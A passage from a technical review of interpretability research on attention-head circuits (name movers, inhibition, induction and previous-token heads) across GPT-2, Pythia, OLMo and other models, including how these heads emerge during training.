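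Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which could have used the same shortcut but relied on composition instead. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93 percentage points, and removing it from the keys lowered accuracy by about 27. Query and value composition are also the two kinds that connect the later stages of the chain in GPT-2 small, although in Adhikari's model a single early head has to supply everything.

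## Whether the name-mover chain recurs in other tasks and models

The chain that ends in the name movers was found in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, so it could be specific to that model or task. Researchers who trace connections between heads have found much the same chain in other GPT-2 and Pythia models. Xu instead removed whole groups of heads from three models of about one billion active parameters, and found that a different group mattered most in each. Much of the disagreement comes from how the experiments select heads and measure the damage.

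### The chain in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path-patching search on GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. On all 1,000 IOI sentences they used, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Working backward from the logits, the team found a large set of mover heads, then three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 that act on the movers' queries, and then duplicate-token and induction heads that act on the inhibition heads' values. These heads are linked in the same order and through the same inputs as in GPT-2 small. The team didn't test whether previous-token heads supply the induction heads.

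The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to the correct name and lower its logit, which hurts performance. Negative mover 19.1 in GPT-2 medium improves performance because it attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead. It has the largest direct effect of any head in the model. The heads that direct its attention (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) mostly differ from those that steer the ordinary movers, so GPT-2 medium has a second way to suppress the wrong name without redirecting an ordinary mover.

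### Mover heads without useful inhibition

The same team then gave GPT-2 medium a task with no repeated names. A prompt might list a green cup, a red pen and a black bowl, then end with a question about the pen's colour. Each prompt starts with a solved example to show that the answer should be a colour. The model always answers with one of the three colours on the current list but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

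Path patching revealed a partly familiar circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pen" has occurred before. Three "content gatherer" heads then attend from the end of the prompt to "pen" in the question and copy information about it to the end, where it enters the mover heads' queries. The mover heads attend to a colour and copy it. When the team stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to three random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

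The content gatherers take the place of the inhibition heads, but their signal directs the movers' attention toward tokens instead of away from them. Most of the other heads are the same in both tasks. Together, the top 2% of heads for each task include 32 different heads, of which 25 (78%) are important in both. This figure depends on the cutoff, which the team chose because it was the smallest that contained both circuits.

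The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they attend to all three colours and to the answer from the solved example, so they suppress the right answer along with the wrong ones. Replacing their output improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and has little effect.

In IOI, a repeated name marks what to suppress, but here none of the colours on the list is repeated, so the model would have to use the question to work out which colours are wrong. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this information comes too late for the inhibition heads to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may run before the model has fully identified the object.

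To test whether the rest of the chain would respond to a better signal, the team overwrote the attention of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover at the last position, putting half of each head's attention on each of the two wrong colours. The rest of the model ran normally.

| Heads with overwritten attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
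| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes, but it is not a way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The negative mover's result is unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because these heads are supposed to act through the movers. After the intervention, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. One inhibition head, 12.3, also lowers the logits of the colours directly, but the team found this effect too small to explain the gain.

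The connection from inhibition heads to movers therefore exists in this model whether or not the task uses it. Someone who studied only the colour task would find working movers but could easily miss the inhibition heads, which receive no useful input in that task.

Movers also appear in tasks where inhibition has no obvious role. When GPT-2 medium completes "The capital of France is", seven late heads attend to the country and promote its capital. Four of the seven are also movers in both IOI and the colour task. The rest of the circuit is mostly MLPs and includes none of the inhibition heads. This supports the earlier conclusion that a mover needs inhibition only when it must choose between candidates.

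Inhibition heads also act on words other than names. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a shopping list followed by the order in which all but one of the items were bought, and the model had to supply the missing item. The inhibition heads attended to the items that had already appeared twice, much as they attend to the second John in IOI. With three items, the model was right 64% of the time, and accuracy rose to 86% when the team set three components of the inhibition heads to values that point the mover towards the right item's place in the list. This intervention also uses the right answer. In ordinary web text, the same heads are often active in lists, where they attend from a comma to earlier items.

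### The chain in Pythia

GPT-2 medium is closely related to GPT-2 small, so finding the chain in both is weak evidence that it occurs in models trained by other people on other data. The Pythia models are a better test because a different organisation trained them on different text, and they use rotary position encoding.

Merullo and colleagues path-patched Pythia-160m on IOI and found an inhibition head, 6.6, that acts on a mover, 9.5. As in GPT-2 small, a single component of the inhibition head carries most of the signal. The weights also point to the previous link in the chain, because an induction head, 4.11, writes strongly in the direction that this component reads through its values. (This is unrelated to the previous-token head that happens to have the same number in GPT-2 small.)

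Path patching supports the link from head 6.6 to head 9.5. The evidence for the link from head 4.11 to head 6.6 is weaker. It is a composition score, and the team left further analysis of that link to future work.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the whole chain across the Pythia family, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest doesn't learn IOI, so the comparison starts at 160 million. To check whether the others use the same algorithm, the team calculated a share for each of three steps:

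share = total effect of heads of the expected type ÷ total effect of all heads that could act at that step

They measured the effects by path patching and used absolute values, so a head that pushes towards the wrong name counts as much as one that pushes towards the right name.

| Step | What the heads act on | Expected types |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Logit difference, directly | Name movers and copy-suppression heads |
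| Middle | Name movers | Inhibition heads |
| First | Inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads |

A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier token that the model is already likely to predict, and lowers its logit.

The team classified name movers and inhibition heads by their effects as well as their attention. A name mover had to copy the names it attended to. Removing an inhibition head's position signal had to lower the logit difference through the name movers, reduce their attention to the right name and increase their attention to the wrong one. The test for heads in the first step was looser. They needed an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, and the team then inspected their attention patterns.

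The share was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50%, so most of the measured influence at each step usually came from heads of the expected type, in models that differ more than seventeenfold in size. This is good evidence that the chain recurs within the Pythia family, but with a share of 50%, unidentified heads could still have a lot of influence. Like the search in GPT-2 medium, the measures also begin with the induction and duplicate-token heads, so they don't test whether induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

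Tigges and colleagues repeated the measurements at many points during training. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly level even when individual heads changed their roles. In Pythia-160m, for example, head 4.6 suddenly stopped acting as a name mover after about 30 billion tokens, but the model could still do the task. So the chain seems to recur as a set of roles that different heads can fill at different times.

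Not every role appears in every model. The circuit in Pythia-160m lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Duplicate-token and induction heads both detect repeated names, so induction heads alone are apparently enough for this in the smaller model.

Larger models also tend to spread each role over more heads. In Pythia, the number of components in the IOI circuit correlated with model size at 0.72. A preliminary search by Merullo and colleagues found a similar trend in the larger GPT-2 models. They compared the ten most important heads for IOI with the ten most important for the colour task, looking only at direct effects on the logits. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten IOI heads still acted as movers in the colour task and one as a negative mover, although other heads were more important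 for that task.

### The same type of head can help or hurt

Copy-suppression heads hurt performance on IOI in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. In GPT-2 small, they are the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. In Pythia, they lower the wrong name's logit.

Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already strongly predicts both names by the time these heads run, and that the heads then suppress the name that occurs most often, which in IOI is the wrong one. The heads do this without relying on the inhibition heads, whereas Pythia's name movers depend on them. Negative mover 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also helps by suppressing the repeated name, so the difference is not simply between GPT-2 and Pythia.

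A copy-suppression head's effect therefore depends on which names the earlier layers favour and where the head attends, so recognising one in a new model is not enough to predict whether it will help or hurt. The helpful ones also make inhibition heads harder to identify, because both types attend to the repeated name and make the model less likely to predict it. Only tracing a head's connections can show whether it does this by steering a name mover or by lowering the name's logit directly.

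### Removing groups of heads in three models

The main evidence against a common chain comes from Xu, who tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on 500 IOI sentences. In each model, Xu used the selectivity thresholds described earlier to select previous-token and induction heads. The name movers were the five heads with the highest ratio of attention to the right name over the wrong one. The inhibition heads were the five that attended most to the wrong name, provided they attended to it at least twice as much as to the right one.

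Xu then removed one group at a time by replacing each head's output with its average over the test sentences. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token | Induction | Name mover | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

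The previous-token heads matter most in Pythia, the inhibition heads in OLMo and the name movers in OLMoE. If these models used the chain from GPT-2 small, one might expect each group to matter in all three.

The comparison with random heads supports some of these results better than others. Removing five random heads from the same layers as OLMoE's name movers caused an average loss of only 0.5 points (standard deviation 5.1), so the 18-point loss is clearly specific to the name movers. In OLMo, the same control lost 9.6 points (standard deviation 8.8), which makes the 17-point loss much less convincing. The inhibition heads stand out from the random heads in both Pythia and OLMo.

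The largest loss in the table, 82 points in Pythia, is harder to judge because Xu's ten-draw controls for IOI don't include the previous-token heads. In a control from another task, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, random sets of five heads from layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 of Pythia changed accuracy by anything from +1 to −73 points. The previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 7, so some of the 82-point loss could be general damage to the model.

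Even if the entire drop in performance is specific to previous-token heads, it doesn't confirm that Pythia uses the same route as GPT-2 small, where these heads act through the induction heads. In Pythia, removing the three induction heads that Xu identified lowered performance by only one point. The previous-token heads must either matter for some other reason or pass information to additional heads that can do the same job as those three.

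### The other tasks and the five outcomes

Xu ran similar experiments on three more tasks. In "greater-than", the model completes a sentence about something that lasted from one year to another, and the second year has to be later than the first. In "successor", it continues sequences of days, months or numbers. In "variable binding", the text states where two people live, and the model has to recall the city of one of them. For each task, Xu selected five heads with an attention pattern that seemed suited to it, and compared them with the previous-token and induction heads. The table shows the main results, again in percentage points:

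| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Task-specific heads, −69 | Task-specific heads, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Task-specific heads, −38; previous-token heads, −28 | Task-specific heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific heads, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve task-model combinations share a most important group of heads with a comparable effect. This depends on what counts as comparable, since previous-token heads matter most for variable binding in both OLMo and OLMoE, where removing them causes losses of 32 and 38 points. Some other results are also less distinctive than they look. For example, the 81-point loss in OLMo came from removing five heads in the first layer, where removing five random heads caused an average loss of 57.5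 points.

To describe the variety of results, Xu sorts them into five categories:

- A primary cause has the largest effect on the task in that model, and at least three times the effect of random heads.
- A secondary cause also has at least three times the effect of random heads, and usually costs 10 points or more, but another group matters more.
- A correlate has the expected attention pattern, but removing it makes little difference.
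- An interferer makes the model worse, so removing it improves performance.
- A null result is about what one would expect from random heads.

Xu applies the categories loosely. He classes OLMo's name movers as a partial secondary cause, although they had only 1.8 times the effect of random heads, and Pythia's as a correlate, although accuracy rose by 7 points without them. The only clear interferers are the five heads in Pythia's variable-binding test. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text, and removing any one of the five raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

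The categories also describe the effect of removing a group from an otherwise intact model, not what the group normally does. The name movers of GPT-2 small normally copy the answer, but they would probably count as a correlate by this standard because backup heads make up for their loss.

Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, use previous-token heads as the basis for complex tasks. In OLMoE, these heads mattered most on three of the four tasks, but on greater-than they barely beat the task-specific heads (6 points against 5). Xu acknowledges that the proposal rests on this one model.

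### Why the results seem to conflict

Tigges and colleagues found name movers and inhibition heads at work in all the Pythia models they studied, some smaller and some larger than Pythia 1B. Xu found that Pythia 1B does slightly better without its name movers. Both results can be correct because the two experiments test different things.

One difference is that Xu selected name movers and inhibition heads only by where they attend. A head can attend to the right name without copying it, and a head that attends to the wrong name could be an inhibition head or a copy-suppression head. For example, negative mover 19.1 in GPT-2 medium would probably pass Xu's test for inhibition heads, although it lowers the wrong name's logit directly.

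The positions of the heads suggest that this matters in practice. An inhibition head can steer only name movers in later layers. In OLMoE, all five name movers are in layers 9 to 12, but three of Xu's five inhibition heads, including the one that attends most to the wrong name, are in layer 13, so those three can't steer any of the listed name movers. In OLMo, the strongest inhibition candidate is also in layer 13, too late to steer four of the five name movers. Xu says the OLMo heads write a signal that reduces the wrong name's logit, which fits copy suppression at least as well as inhibition.

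The choice of measure also matters. Xu counted an answer as right only if the correct name outranked every other token in the vocabulary, while the logit difference that Tigges and colleagues used compares only the two names. In all three of Xu's models, the right name outranked the wrong one on at least 99.6% of the sentences. In nearly all of their errors, therefore, some other token ranked first, such as "the" or a punctuation mark.

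This makes the increases in accuracy much less puzzling. Accuracy rose by 26 points when OLMoE lost its previous-token heads, but even before that, the model had almost never ranked the wrong name above the right one. The gain must therefore have come almost entirely from sentences where the right name now outranked an unrelated token. It doesn't show that previous-token heads interfere with the choice between names. The smaller increases in Pythia and OLMo have the same explanation.

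Accuracy can also hide a large effect. Removing OLMoE's inhibition heads changed its accuracy by only one point, but the logit difference, the measure most IOI research uses, fell by about three quarters, from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu notes this and recommends reporting both measures. In OLMo, removing the task-specific heads for the greater-than task also left accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the logit difference by 1.98.

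Parallel routes are another reason removing a group can give a misleading result. In Pythia, removing the name movers raised accuracy by 7 points and removing the inhibition heads lowered it by 33. If the two groups acted independently, removing both should lower accuracy by about 26 points, but the drop was 53. The logit difference also fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so on average the wrong name had the higher logit. The name movers evidently contribute, but their contribution shows up only when the inhibition heads are missing too.

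The same caution applies to the small effect of the induction heads. Xu had no separate group for duplicate-token heads, which also feed the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, so the experiment can't show whether the duplicate-token heads kept the chain working in the three larger models.

These problems don't fully explain the disagreement. The previous-token heads may well matter more in Pythia 1B than in OLMo, and the inhibition candidates clearly affect accuracy more in OLMo than in OLMoE. But the experiment doesn't establish that the heads are connected differently in the three models, because Xu didn't trace any connections. To settle this, someone would have to path-patch OLMo and OLMoE, as researchers have done with GPT-2 and Pythia.

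### The "GPT-2 124M" that fails the task

A check on a model with a known circuit would have helped to interpret these ablations, and GPT-2 small is the obvious candidate. But Xu reports that "GPT-2 124M" can't do IOI. The model's top prediction was the right name only 13% of the time, and it preferred the right name to the wrong one only 57% of the time, little better than guessing. Xu concludes that small models can't serve as a check on this task.

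This contradicts Wang and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. The likely explanation is that Xu used a different model. In the companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model with the same architecture, trained on the FineWeb-10B web texts with nanoGPT, a program for training small language models. That makes it a retrained copy, not the model OpenAI released. Xu's IOI paper doesn't identify its "GPT-2 124M", but it belongs to the same series and uses the same name, so the model is probably the same copy.

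If so, the failure is due to how that copy was trained, not to its size. Pythia-160m is only slightly larger and learns the task. Xu's method could still be tested on OpenAI's GPT-2 small, where path patching results are available for comparison.

The failure also shows that two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in what they learn. A retrained copy of OpenAI's model may lack the name-mover chain found in the original, or may even be unable to do the task.

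### Number comparison across model families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared more recent model families on another task. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, presented at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". Four of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the others were Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. All six answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

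The task doesn't involve name movers, but it raises the same question of whether a chain of heads found in one model also exists in others. To find the important heads, the team ran each model on a question whose answer is "No" and replaced one head's output with its output from the reversed question, whose answer is "Yes". A score of 1 means the replacement moved the model all the way to the other answer, and 0 means it had no effect.

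In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 stood out, with scores of 0.37 and 0.20. When the researchers plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation, "Yes" questions separated from "No" questions only after layer 24, so these heads seem to produce the answer instead of just passing it on. Path patching showed that both heads depend on the same earlier head, 20.12. Qwen3-1.7B had a similar arrangement, with one head in layer 15 supplying two in layer 17.

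The figures Bhardia and colleagues report only partly support their description of this structure as consistent across the Qwen models. The strongest connections they report between heads score 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, but 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. All four models have a few prominent heads near the point where the answer appears, but a strong link from an earlier head is clear only in the two smaller models.

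In Llama and Gemma, the two kinds of question were already distinguishable several layers before the most important head, so that head must be passing on or strengthening an existing signal. The researchers concluded that these models spread the computation over many heads. They didn't trace the connections between heads in either model.

This conclusion is more convincing for Gemma than for Llama. Gemma's two highest-scoring heads are nearly equal (0.083 and 0.070), while Llama's best head scores 0.23, more than two and a half times as much as the next. That is a clearer lead than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two heads score 0.22 and 0.13. Llama may therefore also have a chain of heads that the team could have traced, perhaps beginning in earlier layers.

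The study shows that models can give the same answers while computing them at different stages. It provides less evidence about whether the heads depend on each other differently, because the team tested those connections in only one of the three families.

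## Whether the supporting heads form first during training

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from finished models. If induction heads need previous-token heads, and name movers need inhibition heads to pick the right name, one might expect the supporting heads to form first. Researchers can check this by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, or by changing how the model is trained.

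The supporting heads may not form first. Training adjusts all heads at once to reduce the model's prediction error. A previous-token head may do little to reduce that error until a later head uses its output, and an induction head does little until it has something to match. The two may therefore have to develop together.

### Supplying parts of the circuit from the start

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes experiments that interfere with the training of the two-layer model that matches images to labels. In normal training, this model soon learns to choose one of the two labels it has just seen, but its accuracy stays at 50% for a long time because it hasn't learned which one is right. Then induction heads form and accuracy rises quickly to nearly 100%. The researchers repeated the training several times, each time supplying a perfect version of certain steps in the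 model's computation from the start, which they call clamping.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a rise over about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The full output of a previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper rise, over about 75,000 iterations |
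| Copying of the label to the output | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a rise over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token output and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The induction head's attention | Copying | Smooth |

Perfect attention to the previous token made almost no difference by itself. Supplying the full output shortened the rise by more than half, but it was still sudden. This version also kept the copied tokens separate from the originals, which made them easier to read. Learning became smooth or nearly smooth only when the model had one part left to learn.

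The researchers concluded that three parts hold each other back: the previous-token head, the matching of query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let a, b and c stand for the strength of the three parts, and suppose that the model's error is ½(1 − abc)². Training then changes a at the rate

rate of change of a = bc(1 − abc)

If b and c are both 0.01, a grows at a rate of only about 0.0001. If b and c are already 1, a starts growing at a rate close to 1 and levels off smoothly. Nothing much happens while all three are small, and then all three grow quickly. (The researchers used vectors instead of single numbers, but the principle is the same.)

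An induction head doesn't form immediately even when the previous-token head is already finished. In another experiment, the researchers gave new models a frozen first layer from a model that had already learned the task. The second layer learned much faster when the frozen layer came from a run with the same random starting weights than when it came from a different run. Both frozen layers supplied the previous-token information, but the second layer had to learn which directions of the residual stream contained it.

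The bottleneck can also be matching or copying, rather than the previous-token head. Matching took longer to learn when the task included more kinds of image, and copying took longer when it included more labels. Both changes delayed the induction heads.

### Why the previous-token head can come last

Muşat and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-layer model, the previous-token head is the last of the three parts to develop. The task is again to give the label of one item from a list, here with N item–label pairs. All weights start at zero, and a single number measures the strength of each part. If T is the time at which that number first reaches one half, then

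T(output) < T(matching) < T(previous-token attention)

The first of these times grows in proportion to N, and the other two in proportion to N².

The output can develop first because an untrained second-layer head still retrieves a little of the correct label. With all its weights at zero, the head attends equally to every position, so it retrieves an average of all the items and labels. Passing some of this average to the output already reduces the error.

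Matching can begin before there is a proper previous-token head because the untrained first-layer head also copies an average, in this case of everything up to the current position. With four item-label pairs, the second item is in third place and its label is in fourth. The item makes up a quarter of the average at its own label, but only a sixth and an eighth at the two later labels, where the average covers more positions. It is absent at the first label because it hasn't appeared yet. The item's own label therefore has the strongest trace of it, and the second head can start to use this trace for matching.

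Once matching and output are in place, better attention in the first layer reduces the error a lot, so the first-layer head quickly becomes a previous-token head. The induction head depends on information about the preceding item throughout training, but at first that information comes from a head that attends to everything equally. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would conclude that the induction head formed before the previous-token head.

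The proof makes the strong assumptions that only the three numbers can change, that the inputs are perfectly distinct from one another, and that the question is always about the last pair. When Muşat and colleagues trained all 19 adjustable numbers in their setup, the three parts developed in much the same way. But real language models start from random weights and learn many things at once, and a previous-token head could form early in one because it is useful for something else.

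### Removing the benefit of induction

If previous-token heads develop partly because induction heads use them, making induction useless should hold back both types. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested something close to this in a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3 million parameters. They estimated how each token in the training text affected each head, and used these estimates to select a set of tokens, most of which complete a phrase from earlier in the text. They then changed how much errors on those tokens counted in training, without changing the text, and trained four models at each setting.

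When the errors didn't count at all, induction heads almost completely failed to form. When they counted two or four times as much as usual, induction heads formed sooner and attended more strongly to the right token. Normally trained models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with the fourfold weight often had three. Wang and Murfet report that the previous-token heads showed a similar pattern.

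This is causal evidence that the head that uses the information also influences the head that supplies it, but the evidence is not very precise. Wang and Murfet describe the result for previous-token heads in a single sentence. Their method also didn't isolate repeated phrases perfectly, because it contrasted them with word endings, so the change may have affected other uses of the preceding token. A two-layer model has only one later layer that could use a previous-token head's output, and in deeper models there may be more reasons for such a head to form.

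Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, also found that induction heads form only if they help predict the training data. Models that saw no more than 16 tokens at a time never developed any. In another experiment, the researchers controlled how often a token A returned after an earlier "A B", and how often B then followed again. If B followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often A returned.

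### Emergence times in larger models

The evidence from larger models is observational. Xu followed the retrained GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters through 17,600 training steps. On average, five induction heads emerged at step 840 and nine previous-token heads at step 1,556, which looks like the reverse of the expected order.

The ranges overlap, however. The induction heads emerged between steps 800 and 1,000, and the previous-token heads between steps 800 and 4,600. Since the checkpoints were 200 steps apart, four of the induction heads must have emerged at step 800 and one at step 1,000. At least one previous-token head also emerged at step 800. Another emerged only at step 4,600, which raises the average for previous-token heads considerably. The other eight average 1,175.

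Xu's definition of emergence may also date induction heads too early. It counts a head as having emerged when its participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which its output varies across the test texts, passes 15. A head can pass that level before it attends to the right token. In Pythia 1B, the ratio for the strongest induction head reached 27 after about 0.5 billion tokens, when its induction selectivity was only 0.2. By 6.3 billion tokens, its selectivity was 172.

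In a later paper, Xu compared the two measures in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. For induction heads, the participation ratio rose one or two checkpoints before selectivity reached the threshold, while for previous-token heads both happened at the same checkpoint. If the smaller model behaved similarly, the comparison dates its induction heads too early.

The later paper also gives milestones based on selectivity:

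| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 induction heads, selectivity at least 50 | About 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| 30 previous-token heads, selectivity at least 30 | About 6 billion tokens | 117 billion | 20 billion |

The milestones count 3 induction heads but 30 previous-token heads, so OLMo's apparent reversal of the expected order doesn't show that induction heads formed before the heads they depend on. One previous-token head can supply several induction heads, so the first few are enough. Removing a group of only nine previous-token heads eliminated induction in OLMo. Xu also reports that, by a stricter threshold of 100, previous-token circuits formed within the first 2.1% of training in all three models. OLMo reached 30 previous-token heads by the looser threshold at 117 billion tokens, or 3.8% of training, so strong previous-token heads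 must have existed well before then.

The results for the other two models can't show which heads formed first. OLMoE had passed both milestones by its earliest published checkpoint. In Pythia, Xu's main comparison includes no checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. In the same paper, Xu separately found a head with an induction selectivity of 125 after 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so induction heads were forming within that gap.

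A formula from Aoyama and colleagues suggests where to look more closely. If B is the number of texts the model processes in each training step and C is the length of each text in tokens, induction heads start to form after about

573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and model size made no significant difference. The Pythia models process 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, which gives about 0.8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that abilities and the heads behind them emerge after similar numbers of tokens in Pythia models of different sizes.

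Checkpoints saved at short intervals around the time induction heads form would show which heads appear first, but not what an induction head was using at the time. Testing that would require taking the earliest checkpoint with a working induction head and removing all the previous-token heads in the layers below it, including weak ones. If induction survived, the head would have to be getting information about previous tokens from some other source.

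### Induction heads that change roles

An induction head that forms early may not remain one. Xu compared the heads that passed the induction threshold when induction heads first appeared with those that passed it at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads that passed at either point passed at both (33% in Pythia and OLMo, 29% in OLMoE). In OLMo, new heads joined the original one, but the other two models also lost some of their strongest early heads. The two strongest heads at OLMoE's first checkpoint had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training.

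Such turnover doesn't always happen. After the 124-million-parameter model trained for another 8,000 steps on a different collection of web text, Xu found the same five induction heads. But the model had already finished its main training, and both collections consist of English web pages.

To find out whether the heads that lost the induction pattern still contributed, Xu removed them from the finished models and measured accuracy on the synthetic induction test:

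| Heads removed | Role early in training | Final role | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in Pythia 1B | Induction | First-token | +0.3 |
| Head 10.2 in OLMoE | Induction | First-token | −0.3 |
| Head 6.1 in OLMoE | Induction | Duplicate-token | −3.1 |
| Head 3.15 in OLMoE | Duplicate-token | Duplicate-token | −3.2 |

Heads that had come to attend mainly to the first token no longer mattered for induction. Removing the three such heads in Pythia when induction first appeared lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so they had mattered earlier. But head 6.1 remained important after it became a duplicate-token head.

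Head 3.15 (L3.H15 in Xu's notation) was never an induction head. Its induction selectivity never exceeded 1, while its duplicate-token selectivity was 152 at the first checkpoint and 181 at the last. Yet removing it reduced the model's 4.8% accuracy by about two thirds. Removing random heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by only 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

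Xu explains this by treating the detection of an earlier occurrence as a step in induction. The standard mechanism has no such step. Query composition includes it, but its direct form can't work in models with rotary encoding.

Head 3.15 might instead strengthen the induction heads' queries, as heads that attend to copies of the current token did in the two-layer model that researchers tested with causal scrubbing. This is possible in OLMoE because all four of its final induction heads are in later layers. Head 3.15 could also signal that the current token is a repeat, which later components might use to adjust how strongly they copy. Removing the whole head can't distinguish between these explanations, but path patching from head 3.15 to the queries, keys and values of the induction heads could.

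The turnover makes it harder to tell which type of head came first. A head that now detects duplicates may have begun as an induction head, so we can't infer the order in which the roles appeared from the finished model. The heads that change roles probably also vary from run to run, and Xu had only one training run of each model. Only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads.

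### Copying before suppression in IOI

In IOI, the order is clearer, and the supporting head forms second. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters through training. The models first chose between the two names at random, then began to prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong one, and eventually got nearly every sentence right.

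Pythia-160m's accuracy was lowest at step 2,000, when it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in only 31.7% of sentences. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily over the same period, so it wasn't getting worse at predicting text in general. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of models the same size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Their lowest accuracies averaged 27.7%.

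Dahiya and Blondin suspected that some heads learned to copy names before the heads that suppress the repeated name had developed. They tested this in three ways.

They first looked for heads that pushed the model toward the wrong answer at its lowest point, and found 21 in Pythia-160m. On new sentences, they replaced the output of these heads at the final position with its average over sentences that don't repeat a name. This raised the logit difference by 0.80, about as much as the model's average preference for the wrong name. It also helped in the two larger models. An average over many names favours none of them, so the improvement must come from removing something harmful rather than inserting the right answer.

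The second experiment tested whether these heads copy a specific name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name with the information from a sentence that had a different name there. In all three models, the heads then supported the new name instead of the original. So the heads must have been copying the name, not just raising the score of whichever name the model already preferred.

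For the third experiment, they identified the head in each finished model whose removal most weakened the preference for the right name. In Pythia-160m, this was head 8.9, which puts 93% of its attention from the final position on the second mention of the repeated name and strongly lowers that name's logit. At the model's lowest point during training, the same head put less than 1% of its attention there and had almost no effect on the logit. 1,000 steps later, as the model began to recover, its attention had risen to 85%.

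Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else as it was:

| | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the lowest point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| After replacing the copying heads' output | +0.80 higher | +0.29 higher | +0.38 higher |
| With the transplanted suppressing head | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
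| Accuracy with the transplanted head | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Share of the total improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

The last row compares the gain from the transplant with the model's total gain from its lowest point to the end of training. One head accounts for a large part, but not all, of that total gain.

The transplant also shows that the early model already contained much of what the suppressing head needs. The head worked with the early model's own activations, so it must have been able to detect the repeated name from them. The early model lacked a head that used this information to suppress the name.

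This order makes sense because name movers can be useful early in training without inhibition, when only one name is a plausible continuation. In IOI, copying without inhibition gives the wrong answer more often than not, probably in part because the repeated name has two mentions to attend to and the other name has only one.

However, the experiments don't show that inhibition heads in particular form after name movers. Head 8.9 lowers the repeated name's logit directly, as a copy-suppression head does, and Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether it also redirects name movers. They also didn't establish that the early copying heads are the name movers in the finished model.

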